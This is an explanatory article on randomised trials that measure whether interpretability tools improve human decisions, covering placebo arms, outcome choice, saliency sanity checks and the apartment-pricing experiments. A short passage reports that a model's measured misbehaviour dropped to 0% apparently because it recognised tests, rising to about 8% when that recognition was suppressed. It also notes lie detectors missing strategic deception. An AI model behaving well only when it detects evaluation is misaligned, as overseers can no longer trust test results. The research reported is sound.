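# Randomised trials of people working with and without interpretability tools

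## What a trial with and without an interpretability tool measures

An interpretability tool is a method or interface that shows a person why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or what the model computes internally. People want such tools because most modern models are opaque. A neural network that screens payments for fraud or reads chest X-rays returns a score, but the analyst or doctor who has to act on it cannot interpret the numbers inside the network. What the tool displays is usually called an explanation, which *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines broadly as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that humans can understand.

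The direct way to find out whether an explanation helps people is to run an experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the tool, then compare how well the two groups do a job such as catching fraud, diagnosing a patient or finding a fault in a model. This design, which is also used to test drugs, is called a randomised controlled trial, and each condition in it is called an arm.

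The most common kind of explanation, by Nauta and colleagues' count, is feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. SHAP, which is based on cooperative game theory, scores a feature by the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. The scores plus a base value add up to the model's prediction. LIME gets its scores by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on slightly altered copies of one input. A heatmap, or saliency map, shows attribution scores as colours over an image or a text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split a model's internal activations into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that a person can name each one.

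### Three levels of evaluation

Most explanation methods are never tested in a trial. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Only one in five tested the method on users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out three levels of evaluation that researchers still use to classify these tests. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task with the tool. If the tool is for doctors who diagnose a certain disease, doctors use it to diagnose that disease, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors or learn new facts. The researcher may use only part of the task so that sessions are shorter and more experts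 agree to take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the tool compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by one person helps another do the same task.

Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it, which makes recruitment easier and cheaper. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and identifies a change to the input that would produce a different one. Participants may instead choose the better of two explanations.

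Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a measurable property as a stand-in for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once researchers have shown, in experiments with people, that models of that class are interpretable. They also allow it for methods that are still immature, and where an experiment on people would be unethical.

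Their rule for choosing is that the claim should match the evaluation. A paper that claims a benefit in a particular application should report an experiment in that application, or at least one with people doing a closely related task. Randomisation does not ensure this match. An experiment can randomly assign crowd workers to arms and still measure only how crowd workers perform on a toy task.

### Uplift, and what random assignment buys

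The quantity that a trial estimates is a difference between two averages:

uplift = E[Y with tool] − E[Y without tool]

Y is the outcome, for instance 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over the people and cases of interest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials that give people access to AI, prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" because "uplift" suggests improvement. The effect can also be zero or negative.

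An analyst who has judged a payment with the tool cannot forget what she saw and judge it afresh, so researchers cannot observe how one person would do on the same case both with and without the tool. They have to compare different people, or the same people on different cases. If analysts choose for themselves whether to use the tool, the keen and technically able ones will probably take it up first, and they would have done better than the others anyway. Random assignment makes who gets the tool independent of what each person is like. The arms still differ in talent and experience, but only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. This is true even of traits that nobody thought to measure, which adjusting the results afterwards cannot account for.

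Strictly, the result is the effect of being assigned the tool, which trialists call the "intention-to-treat" effect. If half the people assigned the tool never open its explanation panel, the average effect shrinks. That average may well be the right number for a manager deciding whether to install the panel, but it understates the tool's effect on those who use it. Random assignment also doesn't make the participants representative, so the result of even a flawless trial on students may not hold for other people.

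Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the same difference as the "behavioral value" of an explanation, with the model's prediction on the screen in both arms. They also prove something odd about it. Imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how cases and outcomes go together statistically, and who sees every feature of the case along with the model's prediction. Write R for the best average payoff such a reasoner can reach with given information, X for the features, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for an explanation computed from X and Ŷ. Then

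R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An explanation tells an ideal reasoner nothing new if the reasoner already has everything the explanation is derived from. Human readers miss some of that information, and an explanation can help them use it or distract them. So when people see everything the explanation draws on, any uplift comes from their limits as readers and will vary from reader to reader. This is a good reason to expect that nobody can compute the uplift from the explanation alone.

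### Three contrasts that look alike

"With the tool" and "without the tool" can mean several things, and much confusion about these trials comes from not distinguishing the meanings.

One comparison is between people who have a model's advice and people who have none. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) offers a statistical framework for testing whether a human with AI recommendations decides better than a human alone, or than the AI alone. This comparison tests the model and need not involve any explanation.

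Another comparison gives everyone the advice but only some people the explanation. This isolates what the explanation adds. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), which reports a trial on e-commerce fraud, calls this the explanation's "incremental utility".

In the strictest comparison, every participant sees the advice and something that looks like an explanation, but for some participants the explanation is a placebo with random or empty content. Only this comparison separates the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of having more on the screen.

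In this invented example, loan officers judge applications in a four-arm trial large enough that chance has a negligible effect on the results.

| Arm (invented) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No advice | 70% |
| Model's advice | 78% |
| Advice and explanation | 79% |
| Advice and placebo explanation | 79% |

The advice improves officers' performance by eight points, and adding the explanation improves it by one more. The content of the explanation contributes nothing, since a meaningless display does just as well. A vendor who ran only the "no advice" and "advice and explanation" arms could truthfully report that officers did nine points better with the explainable system, and most readers would credit the explanation for a gain that comes almost entirely from the model's advice.

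A meaningless display might raise accuracy by slowing people down, or by making them more willing to accept the model's advice, which helps whenever the model is right more often than they are. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites one study in which placebo explanations strongly raised people's agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation, and notes that very few studies include a placebo.

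Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps made with LIME raised accuracy by 0.10 compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13). Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). Most of the benefit therefore came with highlighting that carried no information about the model, and the remaining 0.03 could be partly chance, since the intervals overlap. Without the random arm, LIME would have seemed responsible for the whole 0.10 increase.

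Whether a placebo explanation is fair depends on its medium. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen used an assistant that recommended moves to teach chess tactics to online workers. One group got no explanations. Another got sentences such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they could have inferred from the recommendation. A third got the reason for the move, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The second group's empty sentences are harmless, but random highlighting might draw attention to the wrong words and make people perform worse. The real explanation would then beat the placebo partly because the placebo did harm, and a trial can detect this only if it also has a group that gets advice without explanations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends a baseline without explanations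 and, when the study compares methods, a further baseline with, for example, random explanations.

A trial can use a placebo for the advice itself. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers told participants that an adaptive system was adjusting a task to them, but kept the difficulty constant, to test whether the belief alone would change their performance.

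Even in a trial without a placebo, the comparison arm must be designed carefully, because an explanation often contains facts that the other arm lacks. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written explanations of an energy forecast, using language models in place of human readers. The explanations mentioned the forecasting model's SHAP values and its usual error. If the comparison arm had lacked those numbers, any gain might have come from them rather than the text. The test they count as clean therefore gives both arms the numbers and only one arm the text.

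An effect of zero may mean that the explanation is poor, or that no explanation could have improved decisions on that task. Guo and colleagues suggest estimating in advance how much the ideal reasoner would gain from the features beyond what unaided people's decisions already reflect, and how much of that gain the explanation could provide. They also reanalysed a second experiment, on whether product reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions did not already reflect, and the measured effects ran from −0.02 to 0.01. On their account, a pilot without any explanations would have been enough to predict this result.

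### Randomising people or cases

The simplest design, called between-subject, assigns each person to one arm for the whole trial. The chess experiment used it. Its weakness is that people differ in skill. If some analysts get nine cases in ten right and others get six, a small trial can by chance put more of the strong analysts in one arm, and the difference between analysts will then outweigh the difference between tools.

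In a within-subject design, each person works under every condition, and researchers compare her results with the tool to her own results without it. Differences in skill between people largely cancel out, but working under one condition can affect results in the next, which is called carry-over. People get better with practice, so the later condition has an advantage unless researchers vary the order. People may also still use what they learned from the tool after it is removed. An analyst who has learned from fifty explanations that the model overrates new email addresses will remember this on the fifty-first case, when there is no explanation. Her results without the tool then partly reflect its help, so the measured uplift is too small.

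Randomising cases lets researchers run a within-subject trial during ordinary work. For each new case, a computer decides at random whether the decision-maker sees the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* proposes this design partly because it is feasible where the law requires a human to make the final decision. The design also lets researchers compare decisions made with and without the advice even though some outcomes are missing. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back for trial, so the records contain outcomes only for people whom judges chose to release (the selective labels problem). The design is single-blind, so that the advice can affect the outcome only through the human's decision. In a courtroom, the defendant would not know whether the judge had the advice.

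A trial can't be fully blinded, as a drug trial can, when one arm has an extra panel on the screen. Giving the control arm a placebo explanation provides partial blinding, since both arms then see something that looks like an explanation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends giving the control arm an identical layout with the AI features switched off, so that the effect of a better interface is not mistaken for the effect of the tool, and having graders score the work without knowing which arm it came from.

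Leakage between arms is another problem. If analysts who share an office are in different arms, the control arm picks up what the others have learned from the tool, so it makes sense to randomise whole offices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety evaluations, points to a newer form of leakage in studies of AI assistance, where people in the control group can use commercial AI tools after hours and ordinary search engines now have AI built in. An interpretability tool that exists only in the laboratory is easier to withhold, but a participant without it can still paste the case into a chatbot and ask for an explanation.

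### Choosing the outcome, and fixing it in advance

The discussion so far has not specified Y. A trial with perfect randomisation but a badly chosen Y gives "a credible answer to the wrong question", in the words of the 2026 guidelines.

Trials commonly measure accuracy, but it can hide an increase in costly mistakes. In the example of the invented loan officers, the model's advice might be right on 80 of every 100 applications. With advice alone, officers decide correctly on 72 of those 80 and on 6 of the 20 where the model is wrong, for a total of 78. With the explanation, they decide correctly on 76 of the 80 but only 3 of the 20, for a total of 79. Accuracy rises by one point, but over-reliance, which means following the advice when it is wrong, also rises from 14 cases to 17. If following bad advice costs the bank five times as much as overruling good advice, the explanation raises the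 cost of errors from 78 units per hundred applications (14 × 5 + 8) to 89 (17 × 5 + 4).

Guo and colleagues deal with this by including the stakes in a payoff. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. If she orders it, the payoff is 1 when the patient has the disease and 0 when the patient does not. If she doesn't order it, the payoff is a fixed ε between 0 and 1. A biopsy's expected payoff is p, the chance of disease, so she should order one whenever p is greater than ε. An explanation has value when it moves her estimate of p to the correct side of ε, but not when it only makes her more certain about a patient for whom her estimate was already far from ε.

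Researchers also have to decide how to weigh time against errors. Shymanski and colleagues scored each chess puzzle as the inverse of the geometric mean of the number of moves and the seconds taken (1/√(moves × seconds)), so participants lost marks for guessing quickly or for taking a long time to avoid mistakes. Their pilot also showed how much the result can depend on pay. It gave a bonus only for puzzles solved without error, and they found that participants had little reason to keep trying after a mistake. In the main study, each mistake cost a fifth of the puzzle's bonus.

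The chess trial also measured a slightly unusual outcome. People saw explanations during practice and solved the test puzzles afterwards, so their scores reflect what they had learned rather than how well they performed with help. Both outcomes are legitimate, but a tool might do well on one and badly on the other. A measure of learning is of little use to someone who wants a tool to help a fraud analyst work faster immediately.

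Satisfaction and confidence are the easiest outcomes to measure, but they are poor substitutes for the others. Shymanski and colleagues argue that nearly any explanation, whatever its quality, will satisfy users more than none, and report that their experiment supports this. In Lukassen and colleagues' placebo test, the language models standing in for readers became more confident when given text to read, and the text's content did not explain the increase.

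With so many candidates for Y, researchers who choose one after seeing the data can nearly always find one that favours the tool. The guidelines give the example of a study with twelve outcomes and four subgroups, which makes 48 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, a tool with no effect would produce two or three "significant" results on average. To prevent this, researchers pre-register the study. Before collecting any data, they file a public, dated plan that names one primary outcome, the rules for excluding participants and the analysis. They can still report other results if they label them exploratory. For new claims about how AI affects human performance, the guidelines also recommend a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, which makes false alarms rarer but requires more participants.

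## Why cheaper tests of an explanation are called incomplete

A trial costs money and takes up participants' time, so researchers usually test a new explanation method in a cheaper way first, and often stop there. The argument against stopping there starts from the four steps by which an explanation is supposed to improve a decision. First, the explanation has to be true to the model, which researchers call faithfulness. Second, the user has to understand it. Third, she has to act on it by deciding differently than she otherwise would have. Fourth, the new decision has to be better.

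Any of these steps can fail. Suppose a fraud model flags a payment because the account is new. If the tool highlights the size of the payment instead, the analyst learns something false. If it correctly displays "acct_age_norm: +0.31", she may not know what that means. If she does understand it, she may still follow the model's score because she is forty payments behind. Or she may act on the explanation and get the case wrong, for instance by clearing the payment because she thinks a new account is a poor reason for suspicion, when new accounts are riskier.

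A method that passes a test of one step can still fail at the others. As a hypothetical example, if a method has an 80% chance of getting through each of four independent steps, its chance of getting through all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Confirming the first step raises that chance only to about 51%.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's three-level scheme, evaluations without people mostly concern the first step. Exercises in which people predict the model's output and questionnaires about how clear an explanation is concern the second. The last two steps arise when someone has a real decision to make and is free to ignore the explanation.

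### Heatmaps of untrained networks

Faithfulness is the cheapest step to test because it needs no participants. A neural network's parameters, or weights, hold what it has learned from its training data. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a heatmap can help someone debug a network only if it changes when the weights do. In their example, a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient-based explanation gives the output's sensitivity to each input. These sensitivities are w₁ and w₂, so changing either weight changes the explanation.

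Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps for deep networks depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones and compared the new heatmap with the original. They did this for the whole network at once, then progressively through the layers, then for one layer at a time, leaving the others unchanged. In a second test, they trained the same kind of network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could learn no real connection between picture and label.

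*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, do not depend on the weights or the training data. Both had done well on other metrics that the review covers, so one test of faithfulness can contradict another.

The result is unsettling because such heatmaps look sensible. A method that works roughly like an edge detector will pick out a bird's silhouette, eye and beak in much the same way whether the network is trained or has random weights. Viewers know that a competent classifier ought to use the eye and beak, so they take the map as evidence that the network does.

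*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) presents evidence that the outcome of the weight-randomisation test depends on the images used. Some of its experiments use pictures that contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one model trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. A faithful heatmap should highlight a different object for each model. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient method both passed this modified check, so it gave no reason to prefer one over the other. According to the paper, nobody knows in general what the correct heatmap is. Even a clean pass therefore establishes little more than that the heatmap has something to do with the model, and it doesn't show whether a person can read the heatmap.

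### Predicting a model and deciding with its help

The standard test of whether people understand an explanation is forward simulation, in which they predict the model's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this a proxy task and report two online experiments testing whether its results carry over to real decisions.

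Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on the plate. The AI came with two kinds of explanation. One showed four photos of plates that the AI considered similar and left the participant to draw the conclusion. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Each participant who got explanations saw one kind for half the plates and the other kind for the rest, in random order.

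In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the plates themselves: 18 with no help, 19 with the AI's recommendation alone, and 65 with the recommendation and explanations.

| Buçinca and colleagues' results | Similar photos | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
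| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Of the people who predicted the AIs, 62% said they would rather use the one with photos to assess food. The group also rated its evidence as more appropriate. But they predicted it no better than they predicted the other AI, so their ratings did not reflect how much each explanation helped them.

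Among the people who made their own decisions, the preference reversed, with 63% preferring the ingredient list and 65% trusting it more. But when the AI was wrong, they caught the error far more often with the photos. One photo of churros with chocolate came with four pictures of plates the AI had treated as similar, and comparing them showed that it had mistaken the churros for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A designer who relied on these users' ratings would have picked the explanation that helped them catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, and the prediction scores would have given no basis for choosing between the two.

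Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict what the AI will do, but they can skip it when judging the food. Participants found the ingredient lists more demanding, and the researchers suspect that people judging the food skipped the lists and accepted the AI's recommendation, and may even have taken the extra difficulty as a sign that the AI was competent.

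A small follow-up fits this account. Eleven people made the same decisions in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photos, as the people in the prediction exercise had. Talking through each decision probably made them attend to explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. But eleven people are too few to confirm this, and the volunteers, mostly graduate students, also differed from the online workers in other ways.

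The main finding is more reliable than its sample suggests, because the team repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. But it covers only one pair of explanations on one task, and the contrast in performance is narrower than the contrast in ratings. Averaged over all the plates, people who made their own decisions did about equally well with either explanation, as people had in the prediction exercise. The difference appeared when the AI erred, where the prediction exercise had again found no difference (40% against 41%). The experiments show that a proxy task can mislead, but not how often it does.

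The second experiment also measured uplift directly, but this part is weaker. People who saw explanations got 74% of the plates right, against 68% for those who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.02). The recommendation-only group had just 19 members, however. The reported test also appears to treat all 2,016 answers from the two groups as independent, which makes the result look firmer than it is because answers from the same person tend to be similar. People without any help scored 46% on a yes-or-no question, no better than guessing. They had little knowledge to check the AI against, so a dietitian might use the same explanations quite differently.

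Other groups have seen explanations fail at the last two steps. In AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023), researchers describe a series of their own user studies in which popular, general-purpose explanation methods did not help people perform better on the real-world uses that had motivated those methods. They add that the studies took a long time to run, which is a large part of why quicker tests persist.

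### How many papers test their claims on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count how many researchers go beyond tests that don't involve people. The team, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of scientific literature that includes preprints, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. A narrower search for terms that suggest human involvement left 253, of which they discarded 16 as off topic. They read the remaining 237 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested the method on people in some form. The laboratory's news item, *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, gives 126, which rounds to the same percentage.

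The figure is very probably too low. The narrower search covered only titles and abstracts, and it looked for a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract whose only sign of human testing was the phrase "user study" or a mention of forty radiologists. The team didn't check the other 18,000 papers for such cases. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were off by a factor of ten, the share would be just 7%. Nauta and colleagues' one in five is higher, but it covers only new methods at leading conferences, so the two counts can't simply be averaged, though both put human testing in a clear minority.

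The tests that did take place were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many tests, participants said little more than whether they found the output explainable, or chose between the new method and an obviously worse alternative with grammatical errors or flawed logic. These tests would not detect a failure at the third or fourth step. The papers that report a randomised comparison on a real task must be fewer still.

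Some of the 109 papers without a human test justified this by claiming that their method was explainable by design. Others compared the method's output with labels or annotations that people had made earlier. That comparison can reward the mistake in the bird heatmap, because an explanation that highlights what a person would have highlighted may match the annotations regardless of what the model is doing.

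Incentives also favour proposing new methods over evaluating them. Srinivas's *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* describes a survey that used a language model to review explainability papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. Most proposed new methods, and very few dealt with applications, evaluation or definitions.

### What a trial leaves open

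The chain argument shows that cheaper tests are incomplete. Some people also conclude from it that only a trial on the real task is a complete evaluation, which is harder to defend.

Researchers cannot tell from a null result alone which step failed. If analysts with the tool catch no more fraud than analysts without it, the explanation may be false, incomprehensible, or correct but ignored. An unfaithful explanation needs a new algorithm, whereas one that people ignore may only need a different workflow. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. That remedy doesn't change the explanation, and a null result alone would give researchers no reason to consider it.

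Researchers can partly diagnose a trial's result by testing the explanation for faithfulness beforehand, recording whether people open it, and asking them what they took it to mean. The think-aloud sessions suggest that asking people about an explanation may make them pay attention to it, so it is safer to ask a separate group the comprehension questions, or to save them until participants have made all their decisions.

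A positive result can also mislead, because a real explanation, like a placebo, may work only by making people more willing to follow the model. Buçinca and colleagues cite another experiment, by Lakkaraju and Bastani, in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. That experiment measured trust, but if a model is usually right, a misleading explanation could also improve people's accuracy in a trial by making them follow the model more often.

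Suppose a diagnostic model is right in 90% of cases at one hospital, where doctors alone are right in 75%. If a display persuades the doctors to follow the model every time, their accuracy rises to 90%, whatever the display shows. The hospital publishes the trial, and a second hospital installs the system. Its scanners are different, and the model is right in only 65% of cases there, so the same display lowers the doctors' accuracy from 75% to 65%. A faithful explanation might have revealed that the model relied on a peculiarity of the first hospital's scanners, and a faithfulness test might have shown that the display did not reflect the model's reasoning. The original trial accurately measured the uplift at the first hospital but did not show why it occurred, which determines whether it will occur elsewhere.

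The cheaper tests are still needed alongside a trial, especially when the trial's cases are similar and the model rarely errs. Under those conditions, it is hardest to tell whether an explanation helps people or only persuades them to agree with the model.

There is also research for which no user trial would make sense. Suh and colleagues allow that some work uses explanations to make scientific discoveries or to learn how a system works, and that domain experts can then check the resulting principles directly. If a biologist uses a model's internals to form a hypothesis about proteins, the relevant test is an experiment on proteins. Suh and colleagues believe such cases are a small minority of the field, but they did not count them.

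### Validation without a user trial

Some interpretability researchers deny that validation requires a panel of users. They worry that an apparent insight into a model may be illusory, as the untrained networks showed, or true but unimportant. They propose using the insight to solve a problem whose goal does not mention interpretability, and to outperform the best methods that don't use interpretability. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it.

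They distinguish three settings for such a demonstration. In a "fair fight", the rival methods get the same data and the same access to the model as the interpretability method, and the problem can be a toy one. In a "no holds barred" contest, the rivals may do anything that would work in practice, including collecting better data. An application "in the wild" deals with a problem that people actually have. On this view, the fair fight already provides most of the validation. The more realistic settings add information about whether the problem is likely to come up. That matters, but people can partly settle it by argument.

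A technique called SHIFT is an example. The task is to train a classifier to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses', using labelled data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. An ordinary classifier trained on this data learns to detect gender. With SHIFT, researchers look for units inside the network that seem related to gender, switch them off, and train the classifier on what remains. This produced an accurate classifier of professions, and SHIFT's inventors compared it with the only reasonable alternative they could think of.

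It later emerged that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training on the rest works about as well as SHIFT. That baseline would fail on many similar problems, but nobody had yet shown a case where it fails and SHIFT succeeds. The episode is a good argument for comparing methods on equal terms, since inspecting the units would not have raised this doubt. It also shows how much the result of such a comparison depends on someone thinking of the right baseline.

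A demonstration like SHIFT only partly replaces a trial. A person does read an explanation and act on it, because somebody has to judge which units concern gender, but that person is an expert in the method and has every reason to persist with it. The result is good evidence that the explanation contains something true and usable, but poor evidence about whether it would help a fraud analyst with forty payments waiting. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. A fair comparison between methods can therefore support a claim about what is inside a model, while a claim that a tool helps analysts has to be tested with analysts.

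In the 2026 position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues make a similar division based on who will act. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions toward a goal outside interpretability, and they grade it on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it supports the action with evidence. They want developers who use an insight to change a model to compare the result with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, and to check that the change has the predicted effect and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. When a clinician or other user decides whether to trust an output, the most direct measure is whether explanations improve the person's decisions, speed or reliance on the model, and measuring this typically requires human subjects. The paper treats understandability and faithfulness as independent, so evidence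 for one is not evidence for the other.

They don't want every project to meet this standard at once. They accept interpretability researcher David Bau's argument that curiosity should have a place because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. But they complain that the field has no habit of tracking usefulness. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable.

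Google DeepMind's interpretability team has changed its own practice along these lines. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and toward specific problems, with progress measured on "proxy tasks". Buçinca and colleagues use that term for predicting what the AI will do, and they warn against relying on such tasks. Google DeepMind uses the term for any task with an objective score that stands in for a distant goal, such as making advanced AI safe, which nobody can test directly today. Success on a good proxy task would change a researcher's mind about progress toward that goal.

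The team's main evidence is its experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it judged these by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct a model's activations. The scores improved, but the researchers could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more by trying to use the features. For example, they had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. The team then cut back its work on the method, though it still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody was looking for. It did not need a user trial to make that decision, and a trial would have been slow.

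Some of the successes the team admires don't require anyone to read an explanation to decide a case. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) draws on Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's internal activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The benefit here comes from changing the model, so comparing people with and without a display would miss it.

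These proxy tasks carry the same risk that Buçinca and colleagues documented for the kind they studied. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply to the team's post, invokes Goodhart's law: the harder people optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from what they care about. The team acknowledges this risk and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception.

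In a companion post on research directions, Google DeepMind also encourages work that measures success by whether real users, or at least people outside interpretability research, adopt the tool in production. Adoption is harder to fake than a benchmark score, since busy people tend to drop tools that waste their time. But without a comparison group, adoption only measures what people choose to use, which may not be what helps them most. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants chose the explanation with which they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

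## Lay users deciding with a transparent or an opaque model

One way to avoid unfaithful explanations is to use a model simple enough for people to read directly, such as a short formula. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people decide better with such a model than with an opaque one. In four randomised, pre-registered experiments, a total of 3,800 paid online workers estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York.

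### Apartment prices

Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. Most also had the help of a model, and the researchers randomly varied two things about it. The model used either all eight facts or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Participants also saw either its formula or only its predictions. The two-feature formula was

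price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A fifth group had no model. The researchers built the two models to be as similar as possible and picked apartments for which both gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000. With one exception, the four groups with a model therefore got identical advice, so differences between their estimates had to come from how the model was presented.

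After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict (g), saw its actual prediction (m), and then estimated the sale price themselves (e). |m − g| measures how badly they simulated the model, and |m − e| measures how far they departed from its advice. Departing from the advice is usually a mistake when the model is right, but a careful person should do it when the model is badly wrong.

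The last two apartments tested this. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overprices small apartments with many bathrooms. One of the two was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for about $650,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million, and it was the exception on which the two models disagreed. The researchers invented the other, a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that both models priced at about $1.5 million.

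In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were by far the best at predicting the model's output. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than those who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-feature model departed from its predictions about as far as people with the hidden eight-feature model did. The researchers chose a sample large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference. Following the model more closely would have helped, because participants' adjustments made their estimates worse on average than the model's. Every group with a model still did better on these apartments than the group without one.

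For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). The results for the two-bathroom apartment were less consistent. Seeing a formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model, but an unplanned analysis found that those who saw one were further from the real price. People with no model came closer to the real price than people with one.

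The second experiment repeated the first on 750 new people, with prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the United States. The main results were the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain them. The results are also further evidence against using simulation as a substitute for a decision task, since the formula whose output people could predict best also made them worse at catching a large mistake.

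### Testing for information overload

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far a model's advice changes someone's mind. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's predictions. The "weight of advice" is the size of the revision divided by the distance between the first estimate and the prediction, so someone who moves halfway to the prediction scores 0.5. People with the visible two-feature model gave its advice about the same weight as people with the hidden eight-feature model gave theirs.

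The order mattered because, in a pilot where participants saw the model after each estimate, those with the two-feature formula began making first estimates closer to predictions they had not yet seen. They had probably learned how much a bathroom added to the model's predictions. Such carry-over makes within-subject trials difficult.

Another surprise in the third experiment was that people who could see a formula were no longer worse at catching the mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons. One was information overload. A screen full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment, but anyone who has already priced the apartment has had to look at it. The other was anchoring, in which seeing a number shifts people's later estimates toward it. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate while they could still see their guess at the model's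 prediction. Those who could simulate the model well had guessed high, so the number they saw was high.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a red notice saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and telling them to take this into account. The odd apartments were the earlier one with three bathrooms and a new one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Without the notice, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prices, as before, but with the notice, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

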